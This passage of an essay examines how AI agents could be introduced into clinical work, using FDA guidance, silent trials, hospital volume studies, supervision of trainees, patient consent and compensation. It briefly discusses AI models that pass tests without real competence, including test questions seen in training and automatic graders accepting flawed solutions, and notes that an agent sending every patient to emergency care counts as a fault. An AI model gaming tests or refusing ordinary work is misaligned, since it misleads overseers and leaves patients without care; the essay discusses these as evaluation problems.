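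Under this approach, a product would first work through a large set of test cases outside the clinic. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten areas the tests could cover. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Agents would also have to notice when a tool returns an error, and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. Excessive caution counts as a fault, so a product could not pass by sending every patient to the emergency department. The FDA wants to test the finished product, not the underlying model alone, which is sensible given how much GPT-6 Astra's game scores depended on its harness.

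The next step would be what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, which could use real past cases, shadow running, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a full prospective study. A product would need stronger evidence the more independently it acts and the more harm a wrong answer could do. The paper suggests setting the pass mark by comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

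The average clinician is an easy standard to understand, but an agent can meet it and still be dangerous for some patients. Suppose clinicians fail on 2% of both routine and unusual cases. If one case in ten is unusual, an agent that fails on 1% of routine cases and 11% of unusual ones has the same overall rate, yet it would fail patients with unusual conditions more than five times as often as clinicians do. Reporting results separately for each group would reveal this, but only if the examiners chose the right groups.

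Examinations are also weaker evidence of an AI agent's ability than of a person's. A doctor who can answer hard questions about drug interactions can nearly always read a chart and phone a pharmacy, so examiners do not need to test those things. A model may answer the pharmacology questions correctly and still fail at the phone call. It may also have seen the questions during training, a problem the FDA paper raises about public tests. Even a long examination covers few cases compared with an agent's workload. An agent that makes no serious errors in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 serious errors a day in the clinic that handles 10,000 renewals a day.

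The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Under the throughput rule, this trade is reasonable for a product that starts with few cases and shows its errors quickly, but bad for one that reaches thousands of patients before the first outcomes arrive.

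### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the agent decides on real cases as they come in, but only the human's decisions are carried out. Medical researchers usually call this a silent trial. It can expose faults that don't show up in tests on past data, because information arrives as it will in live use, including late, incomplete or in an unexpected format.

*The silent trial* describes a clinical prediction model that scored 0.90 on past data. The score is the chance that the model rates a patient who has the predicted outcome above one who does not, so guessing earns 0.50. On live data, in the first silent trial, the model scored 0.50. After the team looked for changes in the data and sources of bias, and added clinically relevant information, the score rose to 0.85 on the same trial's data and reached 0.91 in a second trial. If the hospital had gone straight from past data to patient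 care, doctors would have received advice no better than guessing.

A collapse like that is unusual, but some decline is common. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent run in 2025, in which an agent read 884 clinical notes for signs of immune-related drug side effects. The agent did somewhat worse than it had on past notes, partly because the mix of cases and the way staff wrote notes had changed. Its severity grades matched the human reviewers' on 62% of the notes.

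The mix of patients can also change how useful an alarm is, even if the model works as well as before. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run in which 10.1% of the X-ray examinations came from patients who soon got worse, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. A hypothetical alarm that catches 80% of such patients and wrongly flags 20% of the others would be right about half the time it went off at the old rate, but less than a third of the time at the new one. Staff might then start to ignore it.

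Shadow running can also narrow the range for e, the excess failure rate in the throughput rule. If the agent and the clinician choose the same action, the patient should do equally well whoever is in charge, so any excess harm must come from cases where they disagree. Suppose the clinic's agent shadows 3,000 renewals and disagrees with the staff on 90 of them, or 3%. Even if the agent was wrong and the staff were right all 90 times, its failure rate would be only 3 percentage points above theirs. If independent reviewers then find that the agent's choice was at least as safe in 60 of the 90, the limit falls to 1 point. No patient depends on the agent during shadow running, so the clinic can take as long as it likes.

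The reviewers' judgement matters because nobody sees what the agent's own choice would have led to. This problem grows in longer tasks. If the agent would have phoned the patient and the nurse did not, the agent has no reply to act on, and the rest of the case depends on what the nurse did instead. A silent trial also does not show how staff would respond to the agent's advice. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that a system that runs beside care without influencing any decision has not shown a benefit. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for these trials, and wide differences in how researchers described and justified the 75 it identified from 2015 to 2025.

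### Reed's argument for real deployment

Some people, including Reed (2026) in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubt that an agent can learn most jobs without doing them. Reed's essay responds to forecasts of rapid progress inside AI companies, such as Clark (2026). In *Automating AI Research*, Clark gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Many people expect such a system to become superhuman at nearly everything soon afterwards, without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks it would mostly get better at tests. If that is right, there is a limit to how well practice away from live cases can prepare an agent, however good the simulators become.

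Reed assumes that both people and AIs need practice to get good at most things. Reed takes the very uneven abilities of AI models as a sign that they learn what they have had the chance to practise instead of gaining one general intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training environments that engineers build by hand, and one supplier describes an engineer spending a week fixing a single weakness.

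The next premise is that AI companies lack the data for this practice. The internet has plenty of writing *about* jobs but few records of the steps involved in doing them. Programming is the main exception, because the code is itself the work. Reed compares training language models for most other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help, since many tasks have no examples.

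Reed then argues that companies cannot simulate what is missing because, without access to the real task, they can't tell whether a model is improving at it or only at their imitation of it. Even in programming, according to Reed, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. More fundamentally, success in many jobs depends on what other people want, which they reveal only by responding to real offers, a point Reed borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Because this data does not exist until someone deploys the system, Reed concludes that competence in most fields has to wait for deployment.

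The surgical trials count against the strongest version of this argument. The Yale residents practised on a sphere in a box, and then made about a sixth as many errors as their colleagues when operating on real patients. Simulation can evidently teach part of a job when engineers know which part to imitate. Reed is more convincing about negotiation or management, where the main difficulty is dealing with other people.

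Better simulators would help, but building them takes experience of the real task. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interviewer asked Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed about self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation. The two researchers have founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience. Javed answered that engineers must have repeatedly found and corrected differences between the simulator and the road. This supports Reed's view that some deployment is necessary, but it also suggests that a small amount can provide a lot of simulated practice. For example, a clinic that finds one kind of misleading medicine list can put thousands of variations of it into the simulator.

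A reader's comment beneath Reed's essay raises two other objections. One is that a model's ability to generalise can improve suddenly as training continues, so it may master tasks it has never practised. Progress during 2026 gives this some support. In May, Reed used board games to show that models can write good advice about a task and still do it badly. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was learning from eight practice games, and GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games and finish nearly all of them. These models needed far less practice than one would expect from Reed's argument. But they still learned by playing the games themselves, with quick feedback and the chance to start again without consequences. A clinic that waits 30 days for each outcome has no quick feedback and cannot restart a case in this way.

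The commenter also suggests that AI could learn first in industries where deployment is easy, such as online software. Agents would still get the real experience they need, but their early mistakes would do little damage. Cursor already does this with its coding model. It's less clear how much of that experience would carry over to medicine. An agent might bring useful general habits, such as checking its work, along with others that suit coding better than medicine. This is worth testing because some surgeons did worse at keyhole surgery after years of open operations.

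Reed's claim about missing data is also weaker for an operator than for an AI company. A hospital has years of prescriptions with their outcomes, and shadow running adds new cases every day. One agent's experience can also help others, as when Mistral Large improved by reading rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. For routine renewals, most of what an agent needs to learn may already be on file. But the records don't cover the results of actions no clinician has taken, or how people will treat the agent. Patients may ignore a change of dose when it comes from software, and pharmacists may check its prescriptions less carefully than a new doctor's. The clinic will find out only when the agent starts handling live cases.

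## Deciding where the early cases go and who agrees to them

Before the agent handles a live case, the operator has to choose where it will work and whose cases it will take. Surgeons and health officials have argued since the 1970s over whether a few hospitals should do most of the difficult operations. The evidence from that debate is useful for deciding whether an agent should start in one clinic or several.

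### Busy hospitals have fewer deaths

The *volume-outcome relation* is the finding that hospitals and surgeons who do more of a procedure tend to have better results. *Should operations be regionalized?* (Luft, Bunker and Enthoven, 1979) compared death rates for 12 kinds of operation in 1,498 American hospitals. For open-heart surgery, coronary bypass, blood-vessel surgery and one common prostate operation, hospitals that did at least 200 a year had death rates 25% to 41% lower than hospitals that did fewer, adjusted for case mix. For hip replacement, hospitals that did 50 to 100 a year had nearly the same death rate as those that did 200 or more. For gallbladder removal, the study found no relation between volume and death rate.

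*Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality* (Hoffman, 2002) summarises a much larger comparison that John Birkmeyer and colleagues made in 2002. It covered 2.5 million patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, who had one of 14 heart, blood-vessel or cancer operations. Busier hospitals had lower death rates for all 14, but the gap varied widely. For removing part of the pancreas, the death rate was 16.3% at the least busy hospitals and 3.8% at the busiest. For clearing a blocked artery in the neck, the rates were 1.7% and 1.5%.

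Pancreatic surgery had the widest gap in death rates between the least busy and busiest hospitals. But if the least busy hospitals had matched the busiest, 32 fewer patients a year would have died after pancreatic surgery and 314 fewer after coronary bypass, because bypass is far more common. An operator who looks only for an agent's most dangerous task could similarly overlook a small excess risk in a task the agent does often.

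### Practice or selection

Luft and colleagues offered two explanations. Hospitals may improve with practice, or doctors may send more patients to hospitals that are already good. Luft and colleagues supported concentrating some operations in either case, because a patient gains by going to the better hospital. But sending more patients to a mediocre hospital should improve it only if practice is the cause.

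Between 1998 and 2007, some Swedish hospitals stopped doing cancer surgery and their patients went elsewhere. The remaining hospitals became busier for reasons that had little to do with their own quality, which made this a good test of whether treating more patients improves results. *Estimating returns to hospital volume* (Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström, 2019) examined more than 100,000 treatment episodes and found that the extra volume substantially improved survival. An earlier version of the study, *Learning-by-Doing in a High-Skill Profession when Stakes are High*, reports that changes in the mix of patients did not explain the result.

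Emergencies provide another test, because someone with a broken hip has little opportunity to choose a hospital. Paktinat, Ugolini and Verzulli (2026) found that emergency hip-fracture patients in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna were less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals that had done more of these operations in the past. The effect was stronger when they looked further back, as one would expect if experience accumulates. Some other studies use the distance from a patient's home to a busy hospital, assuming that distance affects where people go but not how ill they are. One of these, *Optimal surgeon and hospital volume thresholds to reduce mortality*, estimated that the odds of dying after a bypass were about four times as high at low-volume hospitals. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 12.6 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

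Practice therefore seems to explain part of the relation, though nobody knows how much for most operations. It may improve treatment decisions as well as surgical skill. Huguet, Joutard and colleagues (2022), in *What underlies the observed hospital volume-outcome relationship?*, asked whether busy hospitals treat ovarian cancer better because their surgeons operate better or because their doctors choose better treatments, such as chemotherapy before surgery for some patients. They estimated that the share of patients whose whole tumour is removed would rise by 15.5 percentage points if everyone were treated at busy centres, and by 8.3 points if patients stayed where they were and the busy centres coordinated only the treatment decisions. These estimates are tentative, because the study had only 355 patients and a simpler version of the analysis found no effect of volume. Coordinating decisions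 from busy centres suits AI agents well, since it is much easier to send a decision to a distant clinic than to move the patient.

An operator can accidentally create the selection problem with agents. If a clinic gives an agent more of the cases that the agent handles well, the agent's volume and success rate will rise together even if it learns nothing. This is another reason to assign some cases at random.

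### What minimum-volume rules have achieved

Some insurers and governments have based rules on the volume-outcome relation. In the United States, the Leapfrog Group, a consortium that provided health insurance to more than 33 million people, set annual minimums for hospitals, including 500 coronary bypasses and 6 removals of the oesophagus for cancer. Its members encouraged patients to use hospitals that met these minimums, sometimes with financial incentives. HealthDay's *Hospital Volume May Affect Surgical Mortality Rate* reports that deaths after several high-risk operations fell over the following years, and that a study by Jonathan Finks and colleagues attributed part of the fall to busier hospitals and more concentrated surgery. But Finks told Physician's Weekly that other measures, such as checklists and feedback on results, would probably do more for most high-risk operations. He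 would still send patients to busy centres for surgery on the pancreas or oesophagus.

Germany has had legal minimum caseloads since 2004, but for years many hospitals ignored them. From 2005 to 2007, between 5% and 75% of hospitals fell short, depending on the treatment, according to *Volume-outcome relationship and minimum volume regulations in the German hospital sector*. Enforcement became stricter in 2019. A hospital now needs insurers to accept its forecast that it will reach the minimum, and insurers don't pay for operations done without that approval (Ärzte Zeitung, 2025). In 2023, Germany also raised the minimum for complex oesophageal surgery from 10 operations a year to 26. The rules changed where patients go. The number of hospitals doing this surgery fell from 271 in 2020 to 134 in 2024, and the average hospital's caseload rose from 17 to 31, according to the *Qualitätsmonitor*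 (2026) from WIdO, the research institute of the insurer AOK.

It's less clear that the minimums saved lives. *Krankenhausindividuelle Prognosen, Evaluation der Mindestmengenregelung im Zeitverlauf 2016-2021 und Modellierung von Kooperationsregionen* (de Cruppé, Ji and Geraedts, 2026) compared German hospitals above and below the old minimums. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the death rate after oesophageal surgery was 9.5% at hospitals below the minimum and 7.2% at the others. For pancreatic surgery, the rates were 12.2% and 8.4%. This comparison has the same weakness as the early American ones, because better hospitals may attract more patients. Few studies have compared results with and without the rules, which is necessary to learn whether the rules themselves help. *The effect of minimum volume standards in hospitals (MIVOS)*, a 2025 review by Pieper, Mathes and colleagues,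 included just nine studies from nearly 13,000 database records, according to *Development of a core outcome set for studies on centralization of healthcare*. DocCheck's *Mindestmengen ohne Meister keine Übung* reports that the review found no consistent improvement in patients' outcomes. The rules may have been too lax to have a measurable effect, or there may have been too few studies to detect one.

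De Cruppé and colleagues also found that, for stem-cell transplants, hospitals below the minimum had lower adjusted death rates than those that met it (3.8% compared with 5.0%). The smaller hospitals mostly gave patients their own cells back, which is much safer than using a donor's, but both counted as the same procedure under the rule. An operator who counts all prescriptions as one kind of task could likewise group cases with very different risks.

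The thresholds are hard to defend. For removing an oesophagus, Leapfrog first set a minimum of 6 a year, while Germany set 10 and later raised it to 26. In Australia and New Zealand, hospitals that did at least 18 a year had the lowest death rate, 0.73%, compared with 5.71% at the least busy, according to *Optimal Hospital Volume to Minimize Postoperative Mortality After Esophagectomy for Cancer*. *Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes*, a review of reviews, supports a link between volume and results for most procedures but concludes that the evidence does not justify any particular number. A fixed minimum also gives hospitals an incentive to operate unnecessarily. In DocCheck's hypothetical example, a hospital that replaces 40 knees a year and suddenly needs 50 might start operating on patients who would have done as well with physiotherapy.

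Concentration can also force some patients to travel for hours to get care. The evidence on whether this harms them is mixed. *Changes in surgical quality and access after rural hospital closures* found no rise in deaths or complications among American surgical patients whose nearest hospital closed, though the typical hospital in the study did only seven operations a year. In *Does Health-Care Consolidation Harm Patients?*, Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström (2024) found that when Swedish maternity wards closed, newborns had fewer injuries but mothers had more. Overcrowding in the remaining wards caused most of the harm to mothers, and longer journeys had no detectable effect. An operator who sends all of an agent's early cases to one clinic could similarly overload that clinic's supervisors.

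New surgeons need practice too. Avdic and colleagues estimated that a Swedish minimum of 70 cancer operations a year would raise survival by one percentage point and close 30% of the clinics. The blog Healthcare Economist objects that junior staff would then have fewer chances to learn. Germany used to allow for beginners by giving hospitals three years to reach the minimum when they set up a new service and two when they changed staff. De Cruppé and colleagues found that at most a third of the hospitals using these exemptions for oesophageal surgery met the deadline, and at most half of those using them for pancreatic surgery did. A temporary allowance for beginners can easily become permanent unless somebody has the power to end it.

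An annual minimum number of cases would be almost meaningless for an AI agent, since a busy one could reach it in a morning. Minimums make more sense for the people who work with it. A pharmacist who reviews only two of the agent's decisions a month will never learn to recognise its typical mistakes. The operator should also leave some routine renewals to junior pharmacists, who learn to judge difficult cases by handling routine ones.

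### Experience that stays in one hospital

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals at once. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of recent operations there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere.

*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003), an earlier version of the study, covered more than 38,000 bypass operations performed in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a typical quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. The study used each patient's illness and the surgeon's caseload in the previous quarter to predict the patient's risk of dying in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in the surgeon's operations at the same hospital was associated with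 a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with an average rate of about 1.8%. The same increase at other hospitals was associated with a fall of only 0.01 points, which could easily be due to chance. In one extreme case, which Huckman and Pisano picked for its contrast, 0.7% of a surgeon's patients died at one hospital and 6.8% at another. Differences in how ill the patients were explained only part of the gap.

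One possible reason is that the surgeon works with different nurses, anaesthetists and equipment at each hospital. Another is that a busy surgeon may have enough influence to get the best team. Huckman and Pisano controlled for influence, using the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, and found that local volume still mattered, so familiarity probably plays a part. They could not tell whether surgeons and teams had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start.

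An AI agent that moves to a second clinic also needs new local knowledge, and the staff there have to learn which of its messages need a closer check. Hospitals handle this problem with clinicians through *privileging*, in which each hospital decides for itself which procedures each clinician may perform there. An operator can do the same for agents and begin at each new site with shadow running. If the agent disagreed with the staff on 3% of renewals at the first clinic and disagrees on 9% at the second, someone should find out why before it handles live cases there. If the rate is still 3% and reviewers find no new kinds of error, the agent can advance faster than it did at the first clinic.

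### One pilot site or several

Sharing lessons prevents less harm when more of what agents must learn is local. On the learning curve used earlier, ten agents that learn separately at ten clinics would cause about 40 excess failures, while ten copies that share every lesson would cause about 4 in total. But if a quarter of the excess failures come from not knowing the particular clinic, sharing can't prevent those. The ten copies would then cause about 3 excess failures while learning what is common to all the clinics and 1 more at each clinic, or about 13 in total.

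Those figures assume that outcomes arrive immediately. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the number of clinics hardly affects the harm in the first month. At 100 renewals a day, the earlier figure of 120 extra failures is the same whether all 3,000 cases come from one clinic or 300 come from each of ten. The choice between one clinic and ten then depends on what the operator would learn.

Running the early cases at several sites predicts how the agent will do elsewhere much better than running them all at one. Suppose the agent's failure rate averages 6% but varies between clinics, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After 3,000 cases at one clinic, the operator knows that clinic's rate to within about 0.4 points, but using it to estimate the average for all clinics gives a typical error of about 2 points. With 300 cases at each of ten clinics, the typical error falls to about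 0.8 points. Using several sites also makes it more likely that the pilot will include an unusual one. If one clinic in ten records doses in a way that confuses the agent, a pilot at one randomly chosen clinic has a 10% chance of including one, compared with 65% for a pilot at ten.

A single site is better for finding rare local faults. A mistake that occurs in one case in 200 at a particular clinic would almost certainly appear among 3,000 cases there, but has a 22% chance of not appearing among 300. One site also needs only one trained team of supervisors, who see enough of the agent's work to become good at catching its errors.

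A good first month at many sites is weaker evidence when they all run the same model, and a simple formula shows by how much. Write n for the number of copies and ρ for the correlation between two copies' errors on similar cases, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. If each copy handles one case, the n results contain about as much information about the failure rate as

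n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 200 copies and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 18.

Using a second company's model at some sites helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Staggering the start dates is more dependable. If one clinic begins a month before the others, its first outcomes arrive before the same flaw can harm patients elsewhere.

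One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix every copy, but someone has to notice the pattern first. One unexpected bleed looks like bad luck to the clinic treating the patient, but if twenty clinics each see one, the bleeds probably have a common cause. The clinics should therefore all report to one place from the first day.

A sensible plan combines both approaches. The agent starts at one well-supervised clinic and stays there until the first outcomes are in and the staff know its common mistakes. The operator then moves it to several small sites, chosen for their differences, and gives it only a few cases at each before raising the volume anywhere.

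### Telling people that the agent is learning

Who bears the risk depends heavily on the choice of site. The *Belmont Report* (1979), on which American rules for research on people are based, warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or in a weak position. Piloting an AI agent in a free clinic whose patients have nowhere else to go would raise that concern.

Courts have disagreed about whether patients have a right to know that their doctor is inexperienced. The best-known American case is *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1996). Donna Johnson had an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the back of her brain, and surgery to treat it left her partly paralysed in all four limbs. She testified that when she asked the surgeon, Richard Kokemoor, about his experience, he said he had done such operations dozens of times. He had operated on aneurysms in that position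 only twice, and never on one as large as hers. He had put the risk of death or serious harm at 2%, but her expert witnesses put it at 20% to 30% for a surgeon with his experience and about 11% for one of the best in the world.

The court decided that the jury was entitled to hear this evidence because a reasonable patient in Johnson's position would have wanted the information before agreeing to surgery. It did not require every surgeon to disclose every statistic. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), holding that informed consent concerns the risks of the operation, not the surgeon's experience. The next year, the state's legislature made doctors liable if they knowingly misrepresent their experience.

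The Wisconsin view is more convincing where experience changes the risk as much as Johnson's witnesses claimed, since a patient can hardly weigh the risk of an operation without knowing how experienced the surgeon is. The practical objection is that patients will avoid surgeons they know are beginners, so nobody will learn.

In *The Learning Curve* (2002), an essay in *The New Yorker*, the American surgeon and writer Atul Gawande described choosing a doctor for his baby son, who needed follow-up care for a serious heart defect. A young specialist who had helped to treat the boy offered to provide it, but Gawande chose a senior cardiologist. He knew that the young doctor needed the experience, and that most parents would not have known they could choose. He argued that when hospitals offer a choice, people with knowledge and connections avoid the learners, who then treat everyone else. If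 not everyone can have the choice, he suggested, it may be better for nobody to have it.

Removing the choice would share the burden more fairly, but it would also withhold the information Johnson had wanted. A lottery can preserve more of both the fairness and the information. The clinic tells every suitable patient about the agent, lets anyone refuse without losing their place in the queue, and assigns the agent's cases at random among the rest. It should also record who refuses. If nearly all the doctors' relatives refuse, the staff know something about the agent that they should tell the other patients.

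The clinic has to tell patients something more specific than how many cases the agent has handled. An agent that has renewed a million prescriptions may have done them all in another country, or before its model changed last night. To decide whether to accept the agent, a patient needs to be told whether a person checks each decision, how many similar cases the current version has handled at this clinic, even if the number is zero, and how often it fails compared with the staff.

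### People who cannot opt out

A patient offered an AI prescription, as in Utah's pilots, can see a doctor instead. An employee whose shifts, pay or performance reviews depend on an agent usually can't avoid it without finding another job. Asking employees to consent doesn't solve the problem, because they may be afraid to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse an employer's request to process their data. Other people never deal with the operator. When a passenger chooses to ride in a driverless Waymo, nearby cyclists share the road with it without having agreed to.

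When people can't meaningfully consent, they need stronger protections of other kinds. An employer can announce the trial in advance, discuss it with staff representatives, and let employees appeal to a manager who has the time and authority to overrule the agent. Decisions that are hard to undo, such as dismissals, should stay with people. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) already requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through a platform, such as a delivery rider.

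The employer also has a stronger duty to keep the expected harm low. A patient might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk for a shorter wait, but an employer who imposes a similar trade-off on staff is deciding for them. An agent that manages people should therefore perform as well as the existing managers in shadow running before it makes any live decision, even if an agent with willing users could start a little earlier.

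### Paying for the harm

People harmed by a learner often receive no compensation. In most countries, a patient must show that negligent care caused the injury. Inexperience is no excuse in English law, where the Court of Appeal held in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) that a junior doctor must meet the standard of the post. But many of a beginner's bad results are complications that involve no identifiable negligence, even though a more experienced surgeon would have them less often.

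Even where negligence is clear, causation can be impossible to prove. In the earlier example, a newcomer's 50 patients had 3.5 complications on average, and 2 of these would have happened with an experienced surgeon too. Nobody can tell which ones, so the chance that inexperience caused any particular complication is 1.5 in 3.5, or about 43%. A court that requires a probability above 50% would award nothing to any of these patients on the statistics alone, although the newcomer did cause extra harm.

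Sweden's patient insurance comes closer to solving this. A patient doesn't have to prove negligence, and one of the main tests is whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury, which is similar to the definition of excess harm. For AI agents, the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts have to consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so it would not help an employee who lost a bonus because of an agent's mistake.

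An operator can promise more compensation than the law requires. If the clinic's agent handles 3,000 renewals in its first month and fails on 6%, 180 patients have a failure, including 60 who would have had one anyway. Since the clinic can't tell which 60, the simplest fair policy is to compensate all 180. At an invented average of $2,000 each, this would cost $360,000, or 36 cents on each of the next million renewals. The people who later benefit from a practised agent would then help pay for the harm done while it was learning, and the operator would have a financial reason to keep the learning phase short.

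Patients can claim only if they know the agent was involved, so the clinic needs a record of which version of the agent made each decision and who checked it. When the clinic finds a mistake, it should contact the patients affected instead of waiting for them to complain.

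## Supervising the agent's live work

Once the agent starts on live cases, someone has to catch its mistakes before they harm patients. Hospitals have the same problem with every new doctor and handle it by varying how closely a senior colleague watches. The senior doctor may operate while the learner watches, stand beside the learner, be available if called, or review the case afterwards.

### Five levels of entrustment

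*Entrustment* is a supervisor's decision about how much supervision a learner needs for a given task. Many training programmes use a five-level scale that the educator Olle ten Cate devised. At level 1, the learner may watch but not take part. At level 2, the learner does the work with a supervisor present and ready to step in. At level 3, the supervisor is close by and comes when needed. At level 4, the learner works unsupervised, and at level 5, the learner may supervise others. Each level applies to a single task, so a resident can be at level 4 for stitching a cut and at level 1 for opening a chest.

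*Bridging the gap*, which covers first-year doctors in emergency departments, argues that the lower levels need finer steps. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* reports that trainers of radiation technologists in Taiwan divide level 3 into three stages, in which the supervisor checks everything, only the key items, or the key items only if necessary. An operator could use almost the same stages for an agent. For example, the clinic might check everything the agent does with blood thinners, but only the dose when it renews blood-pressure medication.

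Supervisors consider more than skill when they decide how much freedom to give a trainee. *When to trust our learners?* lists 21 considerations under the headings of ability, humility, integrity, reliability and adequate exposure (what the supervisor has seen of the learner in similar cases). *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* explains that the difficulty and urgency of the case also matter. Atkinson and Smink's *Allowing failure so trainees can thrive* describes an analysis of more than 7,000 operations in which the trainee's performance best predicted how much freedom the surgeon gave, followed by the surgeon's usual habits. The same trainee can therefore get more freedom from one surgeon than from another. An operator of AI agents can avoid this inconsistency by writing down one set of rules for all its reviewers.

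Humility matters most at level 3, where the supervisor relies on the learner to call for help. An agent can be wrong without showing doubt, so the clinic shouldn't leave that decision to the agent alone. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals against malpractice claims, advises hospitals to set clear expectations for when residents must call a senior doctor. The clinic can build such expectations into the agent's software, so that poor kidney function or a change of dose brings in a pharmacist however confident the agent is.

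### How patients fare with supervised trainees

If supervision worked perfectly, patients would do equally well whoever operated. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) compared results for 24,523 older patients at 77 UK hospitals. About 12.5% died within four months, whether the surgeon was a consultant (a fully trained specialist) or a resident. After adjustment for differences between patients, supervised residents' patients had a 29% higher rate of repeat operations than consultants' patients, and nearly twice the rate of heart attacks. Patients of residents who operated with no consultant in the room did not have these higher rates.

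It's far more likely that unsupervised residents had better results because consultants stay for the difficult cases and leave residents alone with the easier ones than because a consultant's presence is bad for patients. Before surgery, 9.3% of the supervised residents' patients had kidney failure, compared with 6.1% of the unsupervised residents' patients. Goh and colleagues adjusted for known risks, but they too think the choice of patients probably explains these results.

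At one teaching hospital, unsupervised trainees had worse results than supervised ones from 2015 to 2020, but not in the previous ten years. Howgate, Garfjeld Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined 9,999 operations in *The risk of revision surgery after trainee-led primary total hip replacement*. In the later period, 2.7% of unsupervised trainees' patients needed the new hip redone within a year, compared with 1.1% for supervised trainees and 1.0% for consultants. Howgate and colleagues suggest that recent trainees have had less practice than their predecessors. The 2.7% represents only 17 patients, so chance may also have contributed.

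Takeovers during an operation can also distort the comparison. *Trainee performance in radical gastrectomy and its effect on outcomes* notes that consultants may have taken over when trainees ran into trouble, and that nobody recorded how often. The bad result may then count against the consultant. This may help explain why, in a pooled analysis of bowel operations cited by *Supervised training of laparoscopic colorectal cancer resections*, the odds of a leak were 28% lower for trainees than for experts. A company using an AI agent should record who started each case and, if a human was right to take over, count the case as a failure by the agent.

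New doctors start each July in the United States and each August in England, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on who chose the patients. In *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies of these changeovers, 92 of which found no effect. In the pooled results, the odds of dying were 1.01 times as high early in the training year as later (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05). More than half of the studies were of fair or poor quality, but excluding them hardly changed the result. The interval still allows for a 5% rise in the odds, which would mean about one extra death per 1,000 patients in a hospital where 2% die.

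An average over all patients can also hide harm to the sickest. The Boston Globe describes a 2013 study by Anupam Jena and colleagues of heart attack patients with a high predicted risk of death. At teaching hospitals, their death rate was about 3.6 percentage points higher in July than in May. Hospitals without residents showed no such change. July studies also measure the combined effect of inexperience and the hospital's response to it, because hospitals know when new residents will arrive and may watch them more closely. The studies are therefore better evidence that hospitals can absorb beginners safely than that beginners are safe on their own.

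Malpractice claims show what can happen when supervision fails. CRICO reports an analysis of Candello, a database of malpractice cases, in which 57% of cases alleging a failure to oversee trainees involved severe injury or death, compared with 45% of all cases. These figures don't measure how often oversight fails, because they exclude patients who never made a claim. Severe injuries may also make the allegation more likely, if they give lawyers more reason to look for an absent supervisor.

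A randomised trial by Kathleen Finn and colleagues avoids most of these problems. Twenty-two senior physicians at an American teaching hospital either joined the residents' daily work rounds or supervised them as usual. Healio's *Increased physician supervision does not reduce medical errors* (2018) reports that joining the rounds made no significant difference to the rate of medical errors. Ciarkowski adds that residents felt less efficient and less able to make their own decisions when the physicians joined, and that the trial covered only one hospital, whose programme emphasised autonomy. Both groups were supervised, so the trial shows only that adding more supervision may achieve little.

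### Whether to let learners make mistakes

Close supervision also prevents mistakes that a learner could learn from. Jennifer Klasen and colleagues interviewed 19 supervisors in Switzerland and Canada, and 17 said they had deliberately let trainees fail. They had seen a mistake coming and could have stopped it, but judged that the lesson outweighed the risk to the patient. The interviews produced 48 clear examples, including wrong doses and a badly angled needle in a lumbar puncture.

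Most of the supervisors expected little harm, and many had a plan for correcting mistakes. One watched a trainee neglect a warning about blood vessels, knowing how to close a vessel if the trainee hit it. But patients could still suffer harms such as pain, bleeding and delayed care. Another supervisor let a trainee try a different surgical method once, and then had to repair a complication that neither had planned for.

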